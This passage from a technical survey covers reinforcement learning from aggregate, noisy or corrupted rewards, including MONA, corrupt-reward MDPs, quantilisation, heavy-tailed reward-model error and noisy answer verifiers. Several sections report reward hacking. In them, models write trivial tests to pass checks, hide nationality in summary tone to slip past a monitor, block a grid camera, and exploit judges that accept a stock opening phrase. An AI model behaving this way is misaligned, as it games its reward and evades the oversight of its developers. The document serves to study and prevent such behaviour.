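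*Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) describes related work in which an episode of H steps is divided into m equal segments and the agent gets feedback after each one. The regret bounds hardly depend on m if the agent sees the total reward for each segment, but they contain the factor e^(H/m) if it sees only pass or fail. For a 12-step episode, this factor is about 163,000 with one segment and 20 with four.

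Zhuo and colleagues consider an agent that sees a numerical total but not the states it visited, so it can't count visits. Regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes, but they prove that with A actions and H steps, the multiplier can be as large as A^(H/2), even with two possible states at each step. With 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 1,024. Some problems are much easier, and their algorithm did about as well as one with full feedback when it had to choose a few items from a series of random offers.

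### Turning a total into step-by-step rewards

Another way to divide a total is by how much each step changed the expected return. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to predict an episode's return from its states and actions so far. It then moves the reward to the steps where the prediction changed, which is called return redistribution. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.9 when an agent picks up a key, and reaches 1 when it opens a door a hundred steps later. Picking up the key then receives a reward of 0.4, opening the door receives 0.1, and the steps between them receive nothing. Ordinary Q-learning might need many episodes to pass the door's value back to the key. But if the network's prediction changes at a step that correlates with the return without causing it, RUDDER rewards the wrong step.

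Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, examine a similar practice in language-model training. Developers let a model finish a solution many times from the same point and use the results to score the latest step. Jia and colleagues prove that a good score is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following some fixed policy, and V(s) is the expected return from following that policy all along. The expected sum of these advantages over an episode is the return of the policy in training minus the return of the fixed policy. The subtracted part never changes, so the same policy is best under both rewards.

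Using Q itself as the reward can rank routes wrongly. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1 at the second of three steps and another gives 0.9 at the third, with no choices after the first step. On the better route, Q is 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. On the worse route, it is 0.9 at every step, for a total of 2.7. The slower route gets the higher total because an expected reward is counted again at each step until it arrives.

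### Whether anyone has to check each step

Developers can pay people to check each step of a solution (process supervision) or only to score the result (outcome supervision). Jia and colleagues ask whether step-by-step rewards are statistically necessary when an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The usual worry was that an algorithm given only total rewards would need records of almost every complete trajectory that a good policy might follow. A random policy making 20 choices between two actions produces any particular sequence about once in a million episodes, but it takes each action in each state half the time if earlier choices don't affect which state comes next.

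Jia and colleagues prove that this second kind of coverage is enough. Their method fits per-step rewards to the totals by least squares, and the resulting error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

H^(3/2) √(C log|R| / n)

where n is the number of episodes, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C is the largest ratio between how often the policy and the records visit the same state and action.

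Episode totals can reveal errors in a learned reward even if, in some episodes, a reward that is far too high early is offset by one that is far too low later. If many different beginnings lead to the same state, the records will combine them with many different endings, and errors that cancel in one combination won't cancel in the others.

That argument is weaker for a language model that writes one word at a time. Its state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states in this case amounts to covering whole trajectories.

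Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for an agent that gathers its own data. It needs about C′dH³/ε² episodes, where d measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn and C′ measures how hard it is to cover all the places that different policies visit. This is within a factor of about H of a standard bound for step-by-step rewards. The agent has to estimate the rewards and the value of future states together, because if it fits the rewards first and then explores using that fit, it can get stuck where it collects no useful data.

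Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from totals can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step-by-step rewards, even when episodes have only two steps and the transitions are known. A six-digit lock roughly shows why. Suppose entering a code earns one point for each correct digit, and the next step takes those points away unless all six are correct. An agent that sees both rewards can find the digits one by one in at most 55 tries, but one that sees only the total gets 0 for every wrong code and may need a million. In their own example, where the rewards have d parameters, an agent that sees each reward needs about d²/ε² episodes, while the number needed with only totals grows exponentially with d.

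The extra labels have sometimes helped. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained models to judge solutions to mathematics problems, and training them on human checks of every step improved performance by about 8% compared with training them on final answers. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem. The theorem compares a total with the rewards that make it up, whereas a person who checks each step can also catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

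### Plans that an overseer would not approve

All these methods pass credit from the end of an episode to earlier actions. If the final reward can be wrong, they can also teach an agent a series of harmless-looking steps that leads to an undeserved reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), blocks it by choosing each action to maximise

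rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. Rewards the agent receives later don't count towards the action. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward when the program passed those tests. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Suppose simple tests and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the program passes all the simple tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the test-writing step on the total reward, which is 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write simple tests. MONA trains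 that step only on the 0.9 that both kinds of test receive, so the model gains nothing by making the tests simpler.

The results fit this account. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests and earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores. Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

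In another task, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each one from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of an English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection, more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its score dropped sharply, but the MONA model's score didn't. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

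The monitor had little effect on these results. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality indirectly, through tone.

Camera Dropbox, the third test, is a grid where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With accurate forecasts, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With noisy forecasts, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to do the task reliably, but it could still do so with a range of planning horizons too short for blocking the camera.

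*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports published data from the original experiment, in which a neural-network agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the accurate forecasts with learned ones. The best agent with learned forecasts never used the trick either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. The agent with learned forecasts had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so it may have learned too little to either use the trick or do the task as intended.

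### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on actual results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the quality of its decision as the approval. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Yet developers estimate the advantages that Jia and colleagues recommend in a similar way. Scores based on results assign credit more accurately, but they also reward tricks that work.

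The overseer therefore has to judge each step without seeing its consequences, which introduces new errors. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Although a MONA agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, it can still gain by making its current step look better than it is, so developers have to keep steps small enough to evaluate.

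The method also gives up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would have found such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They proposed MONA for later systems whose overseers can no longer count on noticing the systems' tricks. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still usually detect and correct those systems' tricks.

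## Reward sensors that are wrong in some states

In the monitored MDPs above, the monitor showed either the true reward or a blank, but a real sensor can also show a wrong number. Random error that averages out only slows learning, but other errors recur whenever the agent does the same thing. Suppose a household robot's camera registers the bathroom as clean whenever its lens steams up. More observations through the steam won't correct the error, and the robot will learn to run the hot tap because the steam earns it a reward.

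### High scores contain more error than average

Suppose the robot can clean a room in many ways, and a sensor gives each way a fixed score. The score U is the true reward V plus an error X. Across all the options, V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because V and X have the same spread, each makes up half of any given score on average, so options that score 2 have an expected true reward of 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, true reward would make up a tenth of the score on average, and options that score 2 would have an expected true reward of 0.2.

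With 1,000 options, the highest score averages about 4.6, and the true reward of that option averages about 2.3. Selection makes the score overstate the reward, but the option is still much better than a random one, which averages 0. Choosing from more options raises the true reward further. The outcome can be much worse if errors are concentrated in certain states, if a few errors are enormous, or if errors depend on the true reward.

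### A model of false rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) treat this as one example of a general problem. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

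Their model, the corrupt-reward MDP, is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C for each state. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works, and turns every reward into 1 in the shower. The agent knows which state it is in, but not R or C. Its regret is still calculated from true reward only.

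Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and number of steps t,

Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′, s₀, t)

Here M is the set of worlds the agent considers possible, Reg is the largest regret in any of them, and the maximum is over all policies π′. So every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

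The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. For example, the robot might choose between standing in the shower and baking cakes:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

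In the first world the sensor is wrong about the shower, and in the second it is wrong about baking. The robot gets the same sensor readings in both, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, its regret per step is 0.8f in the first world and 0.8(1 − f) in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest, at 0.4, when f is 1/2. A robot that always chooses one activity risks a regret of 0.8.

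### Treating the reward as evidence

The theorem allows any relation between observed and true rewards, so Everitt and colleagues next assume that corruption is limited. The agent knows that some states are safe, perhaps because its designers have tested the sensor there, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that at least half the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

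A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, rather than as the quantity to maximise, can still do badly. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which its regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt, the regret is 0.9. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that seems best, but the same observed rewards could also come from a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has a true reward of 1.

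This is a worst-case result. The agent maximises true reward averaged over its own prior beliefs, so no other agent can earn more on that average. But if its designers chose a poor prior, the observed rewards alone may never correct it.

### Checking one state's reward from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict the false reward it observes in the shower. Decoupled feedback lets the agent also receive reports about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

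Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compare what an agent can conclude:

| Feedback | Report in state 1 | Report in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | State 1 is 0, state 2 is 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is 0 | State 2 is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

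With decoupled feedback, the report the two states share can be false only if both are corrupt, whereas with ordinary feedback either number could be false on its own.

The agent can learn every state's true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the majority of reports is right because at most q states are corrupt. With one corrupt state, three sources are enough. Under these conditions, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero.

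The proof uses an agent that moves at random until it has received every report from every state. The proof's bound on the time this takes is impractically large, at about 170 billion steps for 20 states, 4 actions and journeys of up to 5 steps on average. A better-designed agent could go straight to the states it needs to visit.

Everitt and colleagues suggest two sources of decoupled feedback. An agent could learn values from stories, which can describe a situation when the agent is almost anywhere, or people could evaluate situations carefully once the agent is back in the laboratory. The majority vote works only if the error depends on where the agent receives a report. If a person misjudges showers, she will give the agent the same wrong answer whether it asks her in the kitchen, the hallway or the garden.

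### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that cannot cross-check its rewards can use quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent picks at random from the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In Everitt and colleagues' simple version, it visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them uniformly at random, and stays there.

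Take 1,000 states, of which at most 10 are corrupt, and set δ to 0.9. If 100 states pass, at least 90 of them have a true reward of 0.9 or more. The agent has at least a 90% chance of picking one of those, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step. In general, with |S| states and the best choice of δ, the long-run regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The bound is 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupt and about 0.06 if 0.1% are. It assumes that high rewards are common. If only five states pass the threshold and ten states are corrupt, all five could be corrupt.

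Randomising helps because an agent that maximises reward tends to end up in states where the reward is false. If corrupt states were scattered at random, picking at random would gain nothing. How the agent randomises also matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to a single corrupt state. An agent that mixes random actions into its behaviour will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilising agent chooses between the two states with equal probability.

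Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning (favours higher estimates but often picks others) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
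| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning had an observed reward of about 0.92 in all three grids because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Choosing with equal probability among the tiles with high observed rewards would give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents came close to these averages with two or four goals but fell short with one. Their results also varied greatly between runs, since an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed on it.

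Most tasks don't let an agent earn rewards by staying put. For these, Everitt and colleagues define a version that picks among policies that collect their rewards in different states. It is unusable in practice because it has to evaluate every possible policy first, and its guarantee is weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. They speculate that it would do well in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning, because accepting the lower score would let the agent choose from many winning policies.

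Language models can also earn high observed rewards in small grid worlds without doing what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models did this without any training on the tasks, and that some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

### Rare scores that are far too high

Developers who train a language model on a reward model can't list the states where it is wrong, so they rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most popular form of this penalty in 2026 is still based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the starting model and y is an answer, the KL divergence of a new policy π is

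D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Training then maximises the average observed reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as t increases. Financial returns are an example.

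Suppose the starting model's observed reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. A new policy makes extreme scores more common and otherwise answers as before. The table gives two such policies, along with a second measure of divergence discussed below:

| Extreme scores | Share of answers | Gain in average observed reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
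| Above 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The second policy gets the same gain with almost no KL divergence, because it changes only one answer in 100,000. If observed rewards followed a standard normal distribution, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of more than 110.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed observed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. If the extreme scores are errors, such a policy doesn't give noticeably better answers than the starting model. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in its average shrinks to zero as the divergence does. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

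The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training without a cap on the KL divergence would more likely increase both the observed reward and the divergence, so the true reward could still rise. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. But limiting the reward can introduce its own error. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

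### When light-tailed error is harmless

The policy that maximises the penalized reward multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(U/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For answers with true reward v, the average multiplier is

exp(v/β) × E[ exp(X/β) | V = v ]

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this second factor, which is the error's whole effect on true quality. If the error is independent of the true reward and the factor is finite, the factor is the same for every v, so the rescaling removes it. The trained policy then has the same average true reward as it would with a perfect sensor.

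When V and X are standard normal and β is 0.5, the average observed reward rises by 4 and the average true reward by 2. Training on the true reward with the same β would also raise the average true reward by 2, but with half the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

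Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is 0 for very good and very bad answers, but has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones, whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The sensor is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But with β at 0.5, the second factor is about 3,000 for mediocre answers and 1 for all others. Training on the true reward would produce a policy with about 84% of its answers above the mediocre range, while training on this sensor produces one with more than 99% of its answers in that range.

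### What reward models' errors look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to find out whether heavy tails occur in practice. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on text from an ordinary chatbot but harder to classify on random text. The smaller model's scores were roughly normal even on random text. The researchers also searched for texts that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and increase the KL divergence by 13, so it would be a poor way to gain reward. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they measured total scores rather than errors.

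If a reward model's light-tailed errors were also independent of true quality, optimising harder against the model should keep improving the answers. But in earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true quality rose at first and then fell. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true quality.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. The researchers used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems were in mathematics and programming, so the researchers knew which answers were correct. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

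This is enough to make a larger N harmful, even if both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. With a few answers, the higher average of the correct ones matters most. With many, the highest score probably belongs to the group with the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose the mean for correct answers is higher by 1 and their standard deviation is 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, N is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, N is about 7.

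Yano and colleagues use the formula to decide when to stop generating answers. Nobody has marked the answers at that point, so their method splits the scores into two overlapping normal distributions and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Stopping early improved accuracy in cases where generating more answers made the results worse. The method would fail if wrong answers had the higher average score.

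### Penalizing unusual answers more heavily

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. Its order α, a number above 1, controls how heavily it penalizes answers that have become much more likely than before:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = (1 / (α − 1)) log Σ π(y)^α π₀(y)^(1−α)

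As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. In the table of heavy-tailed policies above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the extreme scores become rarer and larger, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average observed reward. Their proof covers many heavy-tailed distributions, but not ones with tails as heavy as those in the table. It also doesn't guarantee that the true reward rises.

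Like Kwa and colleagues, they found that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To test heavier tails, they raised the scores from a small reward model to a power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and levelled off.

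In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense as text. The scores had heavier tails without any artificial change, and the two rewards again separated despite the KL penalty. Light tails on ordinary text therefore don't guarantee light tails on the text that training produces. But these comparisons used the same β for every penalty, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from the penalty's strength rather than its form.

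Another approach is to correct the reward model's scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty when an answer is unlike the starting model's typical output. This resembles the pessimism of Monitored MBIE-EB and has the same drawback, since the penalized answer may be an especially good one.

Before training on a reward model, developers typically test how often it ranks two answers in the right order. This standard test counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors have little effect on policy-gradient training and others help it. The paper proposes tests that weight each wrong ranking by the harm it would do. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than the standard test did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

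## Language models trained with error-prone answer checkers

A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, so it can't give a bad answer an enormous score as a reward model can, but either mark can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each error. In one problem, the answer key gave a probability as 448/15,625, and a rule-based checker rejected the model's equivalent answer of 0.028672. In another, the model had to add up a series but only printed a long row of empty answer boxes, and a language model acting as judge accepted this.

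Of 500 answers from one model, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

### The average verdict

Cai and colleagues describe a verifier by two error rates. The false positive rate r₀ is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false negative rate r₁ is the chance that it rejects a right one. The subscript is the true reward R, which is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. The verifier accepts right answers with probability 1 − r₁ and wrong ones with probability r₀, so the expected verdict is

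R(1 − r₁) + (1 − R)r₀ = (1 − r₀ − r₁)R + r₀

With r₀ at 0.1 and r₁ at 0.3, the average verdict is 0.7 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.6 compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The r₀ term adds the same amount to every answer's average verdict, so it acts like a baseline and doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. That update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier but is 0.6 times as large.

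This result depends on two assumptions. The error rates must be the same for every problem and every answer, and a verdict must depend only on whether the answer is right. Language-model judges often break the second assumption. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges such as GPT-4o accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step. A model trained with such a judge can earn rewards by learning to open with that phrase, even when its answers are wrong.

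### Undoing the errors on average

If the developers know both error rates, they can solve the equation for R. The backward correction replaces each verdict v with

(v − r₀) / (1 − r₀ − r₁)

With the same rates, an accepted answer receives a corrected reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one receives (0 − 0.1)/0.6, or about −0.17. The verifier accepts 70% of right answers and rejects 30%, so right answers receive an average reward of 1.05 − 0.05 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 90%, so wrong answers receive an average of 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. The corrected reward therefore matches the true reward on average, although no single answer receives its true reward.

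The idea is older than RLVR. Cai and colleagues report that Wang, Liu and Li used it in 2020 for Q-learning in control tasks. Wang's team described the corruption with a table that gives the chance of each observed reward for each true reward, and derived a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. Researchers had already used similar corrections to train classifiers on mislabelled data.

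The backward correction produces very noisy rewards when the verifier is poor. With r₀ at 0.4 and r₁ at 0.5, the denominator is only 0.1, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 6 and a rejected one gets −4. The rewards still average 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, but training takes many more answers to average out the noise. Small errors in the estimated rates also change the corrected rewards a lot.

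Cai and colleagues' forward correction avoids the division. It gives accepted answers a weight of r₁ and rejected ones a weight of r₁ − 1, so the developers don't need to know r₀. For r₀ = 0.1 and r₁ = 0.3, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Accepted | Rejected | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
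| Forward | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.6 |

On average, the forward correction has no direct effect on right answers, but it makes wrong ones less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, right answers become more likely.

The gap between right and wrong answers is 0.6 with or without the forward correction. Under the two assumptions, uncorrected training therefore already moves in the right direction on average, and a higher learning rate would make up for the smaller updates. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every verdict doesn't change the average update, but they argue that it matters in practice because training uses small batches, limits the size of each update, and penalizes drift from the starting model.

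### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

The usual algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for all the sampled answers to the same problem, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts one of four answers:

| Reward used | Accepted answer | Each rejected answer | Average | Standard deviation | Weights after normalisation |
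|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| Backward correction | 1.5 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

The correction only shifts and rescales the checker's verdicts, and GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or rescaling. The forward weights are the verdicts minus a constant, which normalisation also removes. Adding either correction to ordinary GRPO would therefore change nothing.

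Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after the step where normalisation would occur, and divide them by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. This also changes what the model learns when every answer in a group gets the same verdict. If the verifier rejects all eight answers to a problem, GRPO gives each a weight of 0. The forward correction with r₁ = 0.3 gives each a weight of −0.7, so training pushes the model away from all eight answers.

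### Estimating the false negative rate during training

The forward correction needs an estimate of r₁. After each batch, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model trained to identify right answers that rule-based checkers reject. Suppose the checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and TinyV accepts 10 of the 70 it checks. An estimated 10/0.1 = 100 answers were then wrongly rejected. If every accepted answer was right, there were 400 right answers, and r₁ is 100/400 = 25%. The method averages this figure with earlier ones so that the estimate follows the model as it changes.

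The estimate is too high if TinyV accepts wrong answers, but the forward correction seems to tolerate this error. When Cai and colleagues tested it with a true rate of 0.2, its results hardly changed for supplied values from 0.1 to 0.3. The backward correction did worse when the supplied rates were too high.

### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues first flipped verdicts at random, with r₀ at 0.1 and r₁ at 0.2. Both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training with a perfect checker. They then replaced the random flips with the real errors of a rule-based checker. The scores below are the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt across six sets of mathematics problems. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama is Meta's.

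| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker plus TinyV | Checker, TinyV and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

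The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. When each model had eight attempts per problem, two models did better than with the plain checker and two did slightly worse. Without the correction, letting TinyV overturn rejections lowered the one-attempt score for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers.

Some results don't fit the theory behind the corrections, under which random errors should only make the updates smaller. Uncorrected training reduced the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7 to 50.0, while the score was 61.1 after training with a perfect verifier. In another experiment, the false positive rate was 0.2 and the false negative rate was 0.05 or 0.45, depending on the format of the problem and answer. The small Qwen model's average fell from 20.3 to 17.6 without a correction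 and rose to 31.9 with the forward correction. Something other than a weaker signal must have harmed the uncorrected runs, so part of the benefit may come from how the corrected method weights its answers rather than from undoing the errors.

### When learning slows, stalls or reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether verifier errors change only the speed of learning or also the final result. They summarise a verifier by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, a quantity called Youden's index:

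J = (1 − r₁) − r₀

J equals the 1 − r₀ − r₁ that appears in the average verdict. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Rad and colleagues treat each problem as a bandit in which the arms are the model's typical ways of answering. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer. After group normalisation, the average weight of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at the rate

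dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1 and training destroys whatever ability the model had. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as J stays positive.

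They say that a verifier with a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Their equation shows that the slowdown also depends on how hard the problem is. With r₀ at 0.1 and r₁ at 0.3, it gives:

| Model's answers that are right | Accepted, per 100 | Rejected, per 100 | Speed compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 right, 9.9 wrong | 0.3 right, 89.1 wrong | 19% |
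| 50% | 35 right, 5 wrong | 15 right, 45 wrong | 61% |
| 99% | 69.3 right, 0.1 wrong | 29.7 right, 0.9 wrong | 13% |

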